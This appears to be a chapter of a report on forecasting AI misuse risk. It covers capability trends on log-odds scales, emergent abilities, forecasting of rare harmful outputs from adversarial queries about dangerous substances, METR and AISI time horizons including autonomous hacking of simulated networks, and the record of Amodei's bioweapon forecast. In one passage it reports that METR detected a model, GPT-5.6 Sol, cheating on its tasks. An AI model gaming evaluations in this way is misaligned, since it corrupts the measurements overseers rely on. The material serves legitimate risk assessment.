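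Defences can lead attackers to choose other targets. Suppose criminals make 50 attempts a year against each of two companies, and a fifth of them succeed, making 20 successful attacks in total. One company then improves its security and halves its attackers' chance of success. If the criminals keep dividing their attempts equally, the total falls to 15. If they all switch to the other company, it stays at 20. In that case the first company is safer, but an assessor who credits its new defences with preventing five successful attacks a year is wrong about the total.

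Extremists may be more willing to act when the task is easier, even though they don't respond to profit. Righetti allows for this by doubling the willingness of STEM graduates and others in his scenario with AI. He guessed this factor rather than deriving it from the model, because he had no data on how willingness changes with the chance of success. He suggests that later work could link the two formally.

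Treating attackers as perfectly rational would also cause errors. Righetti notes that, according to many sources, terrorists are often poor strategists, and that al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the plan for the September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity. The COVID-19 pandemic also did not appear to make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of al-Qaeda or Islamic State. An attacker who doesn't know that a method has become easier, or who distrusts new methods, will keep using old ones.

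Assessors can calculate the risk twice, first assuming that attackers keep their old habits and then that they all switch to the route most likely to succeed. In the earlier example of two routes, where AI raised the chance of success on the less popular one to 60%, the overall chance was 24% under the first assumption and 60% under the second. The true figure probably lies between these, closer to the second for professional criminals who compare methods and share what works. When the gap is wide, finding out how attackers would respond matters more than testing the model further.

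Defenders take time to respond. Halstead and Righetti expect AI that finds and exploits software flaws to increase the risk of worms in the first weeks and months after its release, because attackers can use a flaw before most users have installed the fix. The longer-term effect is less clear, because software companies can use the same AI to find flaws before they release a product, and a major attack may persuade other organisations to improve their security. An annual estimate based on the first three months could therefore be too high for the following year, and an estimate that assumes fully updated software would be too low for those first months.

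## Reading capability trends on a logarithmic scale

An estimate of expected harm goes out of date when a developer releases a more capable model. Assessors therefore use existing models to try to predict what the next ones will be able to do. This is hardest for the stages that matter most, where existing models may still fail nearly every time and score almost all zeros.

### The argument from occasional successes

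In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that AI models were two to three years away from potentially enabling large-scale biological attacks. He explained his reasoning a week later to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Anthropic had spent about six months working through every step of such an attack with specialists. Anyone could find some of the steps on Google. Amodei called others "missing", because the knowledge was scattered across textbooks or nobody had written it down. An example is knowing why a laboratory procedure failed.

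The models of the time could sometimes supply the missing steps, but mostly couldn't. Earlier models had done worse, and Amodei thought the trend pointed to a real problem within two or three years. Patel suggested thinking of it on a log scale, with models going from getting a step right one time in 100 to one time in ten. He meant these figures as an illustration, not as Anthropic's measurements, and Amodei agreed with the description.

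On an ordinary chart, 1% and 10% are both near the bottom, and a model with either success rate is a poor adviser. On a log scale, the rise from 1% to 10% is as large as the rise from 10% to 100%, so an assessor can see a trend before the model's skill is usable. Amodei said he had seen this with arithmetic. The probability a model assigned to the correct answer to a sum would rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 1,000, long before the model got the sum right.

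But a rising line establishes his conclusion only if the missing steps are what stops attackers. If most would-be attackers fail because they can't obtain materials, better troubleshooting advice will change little. The large laboratory trial gives this premise some support, since novices had more trouble choosing materials than growing cells.

The occasional successes also have to reflect a growing skill. A model that guesses on four-option questions is right a quarter of the time, and an assessor can't use that figure to predict how the next model will do. Every necessary step has to improve too, because the average can rise even if one step doesn't. Finally, users have to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Amodei said that models' tendency to make things up was "keeping us safe".

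Finally, the trend has to continue. Amodei expected it to, mainly because he had seen many other skills develop in the same way. But he told Patel that specific abilities are very hard to predict, even though a model's average performance at predicting text improves very regularly. He compared this to the weather, whose averages are much easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day. He said the chance of reaching the danger point for biological attacks in two or three years "could be 50-50".

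### Five stages that improve together

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance, and odds of 0.01 mean a chance of about 1%. Suppose a project has five stages, and the odds of passing each one are 0.01 with the first generation of a model. Each new generation multiplies the odds at every stage by ten. The table gives the chance of completing the whole project, first if all five stages improve and then if one stays at a 10% chance throughout.

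| Generation | Odds at each improving stage | Chance at each improving stage | Whole project, all stages improving | Whole project, one stage fixed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 10 | 91% | 62% | 7% |
| 5 | 100 | 99% | 95% | 9.6% |

When all the stages improve, the chance of completing the project rises from about 1 in 160,000 to 62% in two generations, although no stage improves suddenly. An evaluator who ran the whole project 1,000 times with each generation would almost certainly see no successes with the first two, about 30 with the third and about 620 with the fourth.

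With one stage fixed at 10%, the overall chance of success can never exceed 10%, however much the other stages improve. The fixed stage might be one that an AI model can't help with, such as obtaining a controlled material. This limit isn't visible in the early results. In the second generation, the two projects have almost the same chance of success because 10% is still slightly better than the chance at the improving stages. Their overall chances differ fivefold by the third generation and about tenfold by the fifth. To judge whether the rise will continue, an assessor has to check each stage separately and see which has stopped improving.

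Extrapolating the total instead of the individual stages also gives a wrong forecast when no stage is stuck. Between the first and second generations, the chance of completing the project rises about 65,000-fold. If it rose by the same factor again, it would reach 41% in the third generation, but the true figure is 3%. The factor shrinks because each stage's success rate has less room to rise as it approaches 100%.

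The total chance of success is also very sensitive to the assumed speed of improvement. If the odds grew fivefold per generation rather than tenfold, each stage would have a 20% chance in the third generation, and the total would be 0.03%, about a hundredth of the figure in the table. The timing would change much less. The same progress would take about 43% more generations, so the capability shown for the fifth generation in the table would arrive between one and two generations later. Such a trend is therefore a better guide to roughly when a project will become feasible than to its chance of success with a particular model.

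### Why log-odds work better near 100%

The table uses odds, which have no upper limit, so an assessor can keep multiplying them by ten each generation and the chance of success will approach 100% without reaching it. Multiplying the probability by ten gives nearly the same result when the numbers are small, because a 1% chance is odds of about 0.01. But by this method a 1% chance would become 100% after two generations and an impossible 1,000% after three.

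Progress near the top of the range is also hard to see on a plain logarithmic scale. A model that goes from 90% to 99% has cut its failures tenfold, but on a log scale of probability it has moved less than a twentieth of the distance from 1% to 10%. On a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, the two improvements are equal because the odds rise elevenfold in both cases. The improvement near the top matters most in a long chain, such as the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

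Steady growth in log-odds appears as an S-shaped curve on an ordinary percentage chart, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. Forecasters often find this shape convenient, but AI progress need not follow it. Faulty questions can also cap test scores below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, but a rising straight line in log-odds will eventually predict higher scores.

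Small success rates are also hard to measure. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the true rate could be from about 0.03% to 5%. An assessor who draws a line between two such results can get almost any slope, so estimating a trend requires either several generations of models or many more attempts with each.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

When Amodei gave his interview, researchers were already arguing about whether abilities develop gradually. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On their charts, performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply past a certain size. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

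Arithmetic is one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of simple sums across several tenfold increases in training computation, until a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters. Because the two models improved at different sizes, nobody could have used GPT-3's results to predict exactly when LaMDA would improve.

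Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which experts took repeated failures as a sign of a deeper problem. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design. Google's later PaLM model succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the main design changes they had proposed. If every model has failed at a stage, that stage may therefore need a new kind of AI or only a larger version of the same kind, and the failures alone don't show which.

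Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. If an addition problem is marked only as right or wrong, an answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for individual digits, larger models got steadily more of them right, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). As in the five-stage project, the probabilities multiply. A model with a 50% chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 91% per digit, it does so 62% of the time.

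Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, and for six of their tasks they also measured how much probability the model gave to the correct text. On all six, small models improved by this measure while their scores were still close to chance, which is the pattern Amodei described.

They didn't think this explained everything, however. Sharp rises also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no digits to give partial credit for, and they couldn't use the hidden improvement to predict how large a model would have to be for its marks to rise. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists also thought Schaeffer and colleagues had not fully explained emergence away.

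For misuse, both sides can be right. The skill may grow smoothly, but the danger can still appear suddenly, because an attacker who completes four of five necessary stages has failed. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues gives assessors some hope of seeing the danger coming, provided they can score partial success. This is easy for arithmetic but harder for laboratory work, where there may be many acceptable procedures and an almost correct one may be worthless.

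Evaluators can also anticipate a skill by making the test sensitive enough to detect very rare successes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists one attempt at this, Hu, Liu and colleagues' *Predicting emergent abilities with infinite resolution evaluation*. In principle, evaluators can measure any success rate above zero by repeating a task until the model succeeds, but at a success rate of one in a million, this takes a million attempts on average.

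For hands-on stages, assessors can observe only the upper part of the curve, where the skill is already close to being useful, because laboratory trials can't recruit enough people to measure very low success rates. The large laboratory trial had 153 participants, too few to detect a completion rate of one in 1,000, let alone plot its growth. Much lower rates can be measured on short questions, which a computer can attempt a million times.

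### Rare answers among many queries

A very small success rate can also matter even if the model doesn't improve, because many people use the same model. If each of 10,000 people has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one gets it is 63%. With 100,000 people, at least one almost certainly will. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions a day.

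Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small number of queries to a large one. They first estimate, for each test query, the chance that the model's response will contain the harmful content. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can have a small chance of producing it. Most of the risk comes from the few most effective queries, so they study how the highest chance in a set of queries grows as the set gets larger.

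Suppose the most effective of 100 queries has a 0.03% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most effective of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are about −8 and −4, so ten times as many queries halves the logarithm. If the pattern continues, the logarithm will be −2 for the best of 10,000 queries and −1 for the best of 100,000, or chances of 14% and 37%. Like log-odds, this method can never produce a chance above 100%. Jones and colleagues take logarithms twice for the ten most effective queries in the test set, then fit a line to the results and extend it.

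The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could forecast from a small sample and check the forecast against a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time.

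The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate falsely reassures developers. The method underestimated in 34% of forecasts. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries rather than only the most effective ones, underestimated in 72%. This is apparently because typical queries are little help in predicting how effective the exceptional ones will be.

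Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, calculated directly from the probabilities it gives each word. A correct answer can usually be phrased in many ways, so this measure misses some harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected repeated responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

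A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a forecast that rough is still useful when the alternative is a test that found no failures. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to about a thousand times the number of queries they had tested, far fewer than a popular model receives. They also assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries and that the people writing them would not adapt. An attacker who notices which wording almost worked and improves on it will succeed more often than forecast.

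The forecast also covers only how often a single model gives a harmful answer. It doesn't show what the next model will be able to do, or whether a user who gets a correct answer will recognise it. The one user in 10,000 who gets such an answer may well be a curious student, and an attacker who gets one would still have to complete the remaining stages.

### From reliable steps to longer tasks

Each stage of a project consists of many smaller actions, so the same arithmetic applies within a stage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to relate a model's reliability at one step to the length of task it can finish. If every step has the same independent chance of success p, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps H that the model can complete with probability s is:

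H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 90% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability the task can be 69 steps long, and at 99.9% about 690. The last improvement makes the feasible task ten times longer, but on a test of single steps it would be a gain of less than one percentage point and would look as if progress was running out. At high reliability, the number of steps is roughly 0.7 times the odds of success at each step, so if the log-odds grow steadily, the feasible task length grows exponentially.

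*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) had already applied the same idea to the time horizons that METR measures. Ord measured a task by how long it takes a person rather than by its number of steps. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. If it completes one-hour tasks half the time, it should complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time.

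Under this hypothesis, we can predict how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. A task that it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as one it completes half the time. The fraction is about a seventh for 90% reliability, a seventieth for 99%, and a seven-hundredth for 99.9%. METR had estimated that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Faster doubling would shorten this delay proportionally.

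Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have little chance of completing a week-long intrusion by itself.

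The measured horizons did not fit Ord's rule exactly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons that are generally four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while Ord's rule predicts they would be about three times shorter.

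People deviated from the rule much more. They had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them only about a 0.4% chance on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the predicted chance as 6.25%, apparently because it halves the chance each time the length doubles instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the average might combine people of very different ability.

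### Whether the failure rate is constant

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant reliability with a deliberately simple task. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

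The models in this experiment became less accurate as they went along. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% reliable on every turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models did better with long records, but not with faulty ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of mistakes is likely to be followed by another.

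"Thinking" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. A separate test measured how many numbers each model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5 would make roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude one in 2,000. An ordinary test of single steps would be unlikely to detect that difference.

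Sinha and colleagues tested models on adding numbers, which is far simpler than a cyberattack, and gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. A hacking agent can often see that a command has failed and try another. Their experiment shows that reliability can fall during a task and that a change in training can prevent this. A failure rate measured on one generation of models may therefore not apply to the next.

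Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The new curve has an extra number, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls during a task. It was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The table shows how k affects an agent's chance of success.

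| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 96% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

The falling rate makes agents less dependable on short tasks, which is a problem for businesses that want them to be right 99% of the time. The lower rows matter more for misuse. An agent with a constant failure rate would almost never complete a project ten times as long as its horizon, but with a falling rate it succeeds about one time in 16. An attacker who can tolerate many failures may find those odds acceptable.

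Both columns are uncertain. Ord notes that METR's original curve fits the data slightly better than the new one, and that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. Most of METR's evidence is near the middle of the curve, where the two agree. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Ord had also raised a more basic problem with inferring a falling failure rate from such curves, in a footnote to his first paper. The rate can appear to fall with task length even if it is constant on every task, because some tasks suit the agent better than others. Suppose the agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. On average, it succeeds 71% of the time on one-hour tasks and 25% of the time on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would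 predict only about 6% at eight hours. Nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks come from the half that suit the agent.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any curve of the kind METR uses is compatible with a failure rate that rises during each task, and most are also compatible with a constant one. Better measurements of the same curve therefore can't settle whether the rate rises. Repeating the same tasks can help, because an agent that is well suited to a task will tend to succeed at it again. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two successes in a row on the same one-hour task should be as common as a single success on a two-hour task. If they are more common, the rate appears to rise during a task.

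Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the rate appeared to rise. In a newer release, the result depended on the choice of tasks, and no leading model showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The test also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If long tasks are harder from the start, the same results could appear without the failure rate changing during a task. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao, its only author, used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and writing, so the results need independent checking.

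It matters which explanation is right when an attacker can retry, because retries help much less if the agent always succeeds at some projects and never at others. An assessor who only wants the average success rate on tasks of a certain length can ignore the question.

METR's data show some of this pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Retrying therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests. Zhao recommends testing agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths to find out whether they also become less reliable as they work.

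## Forecasting when uplift becomes serious, and how forecasts have fared

To forecast when an AI model's help will become serious, assessors first choose an indicator that they can measure the same way for every new model. They decide what level would count as serious, fit a trend to the results of past models and calculate when the trend will reach that level. Because each choice is uncertain, the forecast should be a range of dates.

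The level is the hardest choice to defend. It should come from the threat model, for example from how much skilled work an actor would need an AI model to do at the bottleneck stage. A round number chosen because the test happens to go that high will still produce a date, but one with no clear connection to harm.

If the indicator doubles at regular intervals, the calculation is short:

months until the crossing = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

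The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. An eightfold rise in the indicator takes three doublings, or a year if each takes four months. Doubling the required level adds only one doubling time to the wait, but if each doubling takes twice as long, the whole wait doubles. An assessor who is unsure about both the required level and the speed of the trend should therefore usually worry more about the speed.

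### A worked example with a known outcome

AISI's estimates of progress in hacking let us check such a calculation against what happened. AISI estimated how long a human expert would take to complete each of a set of narrow cyber exercises. It timed experts on more than a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per exercise, AISI put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, at 16 minutes.

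Suppose an assessor had decided that a horizon of eight hours would be serious. That is 30 times 16 minutes, so reaching it from there takes about 4.9 doublings. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The table shows when the horizon would reach eight hours at each of these rates. For comparison, it also includes other required levels and a much faster trend.

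| Doubling time | Crossing date for 4 hours | For 8 hours | For 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | May 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 |
| 4.7 months | April 2027 | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2 months | May 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |

Models reached the eight-hour level by May 2026. On every attempt, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six exercises estimated to take eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. That was 15 months earlier than the February estimate implied and more than two and a half years earlier than the November estimate implied. Even a forecast that assumed a doubling every two months would have put the date slightly too late.

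Six exercises are thin evidence, and AISI had timed few people on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have been a little below the trend when it came out. But with a starting point twice as high, the February estimate would still have implied a crossing in April 2027. AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

Forecasting a range of dates would not have helped much. AISI tested how much its estimate depended on any single model by leaving each out in turn. This gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which imply a crossing between June and October 2027. That range reflects uncertainty about how fast past progress was, but not the possibility that progress will speed up. The estimated doubling time had just fallen by almost half in three months, so a cautious assessor might have allowed for it to halve again. The range would then have started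 in September 2026, which was still four months too late.

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### METR's time horizons

METR's better-known time horizons cover mostly software engineering, with some machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fits a curve to the results to estimate the horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run. The human completion times come mostly from contractors who are new to the task, so someone who already knows the project would probably be faster.

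In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 but were now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. AISI used METR's data to estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. A doubling time therefore means little without the success rate and the period it covers.

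In May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model this capable solves most of the longest tasks, so its success rate falls to 50% only on even longer ones, and the current set has few or none of those.

Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours, and a model's odds of success halve each time the length doubles. If it solves eight out of ten of these tasks, its estimated 50% horizon is 64 hours. If it solves nine, the estimate is 144 hours, and if it solves all ten, there is no finite estimate. A single task can therefore more than double the estimated horizon. How evaluators treat cheating can have a similarly large effect, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding.

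*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. Models also designed tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

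Progress may also have sped up since forecasters fitted their trends. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that, by October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI to develop new models, though METR was very unsure of that figure. If horizon growth sped up equally, a four-month doubling time would become two months. However, the estimate relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

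### The Zero Energy test

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

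AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and had expected it to remain difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Britain's AI minister said in an interview, quoted in Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, that no model was originally expected to pass until the following year.

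The success rate on Zero Energy would have given forecasters no trend to extrapolate, because it was zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for the two newer models, with no result in between. Those two models still differ in speed and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Assessors can therefore keep measuring progress after success rates reach 100%, although falling costs don't show whether a model could defeat a better-defended network.

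The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to alarms, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI considers the results a minimum, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Larger budgets, better scaffolding or human guidance might have improved them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

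Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

Haigh also made a forecast without fitting a trend. He expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open-weight models lag the best models by four to six months. Adding that lag alone to September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, would give January to March 2027. This kind of forecast doesn't require guessing when a skill will first appear, but it fails if the lag changes, for instance because a leading open-weight developer stops publishing its models.

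### The 2023 forecast and the record since

In his Senate testimony of July 2023, Amodei warned of a substantial risk that models could supply all the missing steps of a large-scale biological attack within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026).

Judging the forecast requires separating three kinds of evidence: precautionary designations, demonstrated uplift, and attacks. A developer can announce a precautionary designation when it is no longer sure that a model is safe. Demonstrated uplift is stronger evidence because it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. An attack proves that the danger is real, but it proves uplift only if investigators can show that the attackers would have done worse without AI.

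| Date | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic puts stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 | Precaution, because it could not rule out serious help to people with basic training |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology | Precaution, without definitive evidence of such help |
| December 2025 | AISI reports that models help non-experts write laboratory protocols | Demonstrated uplift at one stage |
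| 2026 | Anthropic treats several models as having reached CB-1 (help with known weapons) | Developer's judgement, partly based on trials of written plans |
| June 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5 has not reached CB-2 (novel weapons) | Developer's judgement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Developer's judgement of capability |

The first two designations came just before the forecast period began. Anthropic acted 22 months after the testimony, and OpenAI acted about a week before the two-year mark. But Amodei runs Anthropic, and a company that expects a danger by a certain date may be more inclined to find it then. OpenAI's decision is more independent of his forecast, but both companies announced only that they were unsure their models were safe, without claiming proof of danger.

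AISI's evidence is better because it comes from outside the companies and includes a comparison group. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This supports Amodei's claim that models would supply missing knowledge.

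This doesn't show that the models supply all the missing steps. The large laboratory trial found no rise in completion with mid-2025 models, and none of the biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but still put it below the threshold for novel weapons.

No large-scale biological attack is publicly known to have happened during the period. This is very weak evidence against the forecast, because such attacks would be rare even if Amodei was right. In Righetti's model, the chance of a year with no lone-wolf epidemic is 99.8% without AI and 98.9% with AI in the main scenario, so one year without an epidemic barely helps distinguish between the two cases.

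The forecast's wording also makes it hard to prove wrong. Amodei had put the chance at about even. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The forecast would have been easier to judge if Amodei had named a result to look for, such as novices with a model completing a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without one.

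Amodei was roughly right about when leading developers would stop being able to rule out the danger. But no one has proven that models had made large biological attacks possible for many more people by July 2026.

Other forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve on tests. Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to match top virologists at troubleshooting only around 2030, but testers found the ability within months. Forecasts overestimated progress on hands-on work, as the laboratory trial showed. A forecaster who corrects for past mistakes should expect computer-based skills to arrive sooner than the trend suggests, but should not assume the same for laboratory work.

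The record for network attacks is shorter but has changed faster. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. In early August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, its highest level, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical. The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how much it helped them, because they might have succeeded without it.

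### Where extrapolation breaks

Changing the test can distort a trend even if the new version is better. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error, but each changed somewhat. Suppose a new test gives every model a horizon 30% longer than the old one. A forecaster who compares last year's model on the old test with this year's on the new one will measure a fourfold improvement as 5.2-fold, and estimate a doubling time of five months instead of six. Retesting older models, as METR did, avoids this problem, but developers may have withdrawn some of them.

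Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people can matter too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in these figures, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the figures were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that error would move the date when the horizon crosses a given threshold by almost six months.

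This matters most when the required level, such as the length of a real intrusion, comes from outside the test. If it comes from the same tasks, the error affects both numbers and largely cancels out. The analysis also didn't test whether METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

A trend in one kind of work may not apply to another. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score. This works best when a computer can check the answer. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures on which progress accelerated mostly concern programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are harder to check. An agent gets quick feedback when it tries to break into a computer, but it may not when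 it chooses a research plan.

The writer Ramez Naam goes further and argues that extrapolated horizons are far too long even for research done on computers. According to his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of tasks that models completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. This is a good reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into the length of a real project. It is weaker evidence about attackers, who may tolerate a higher failure rate than a company would and need to do only a few kinds of work.

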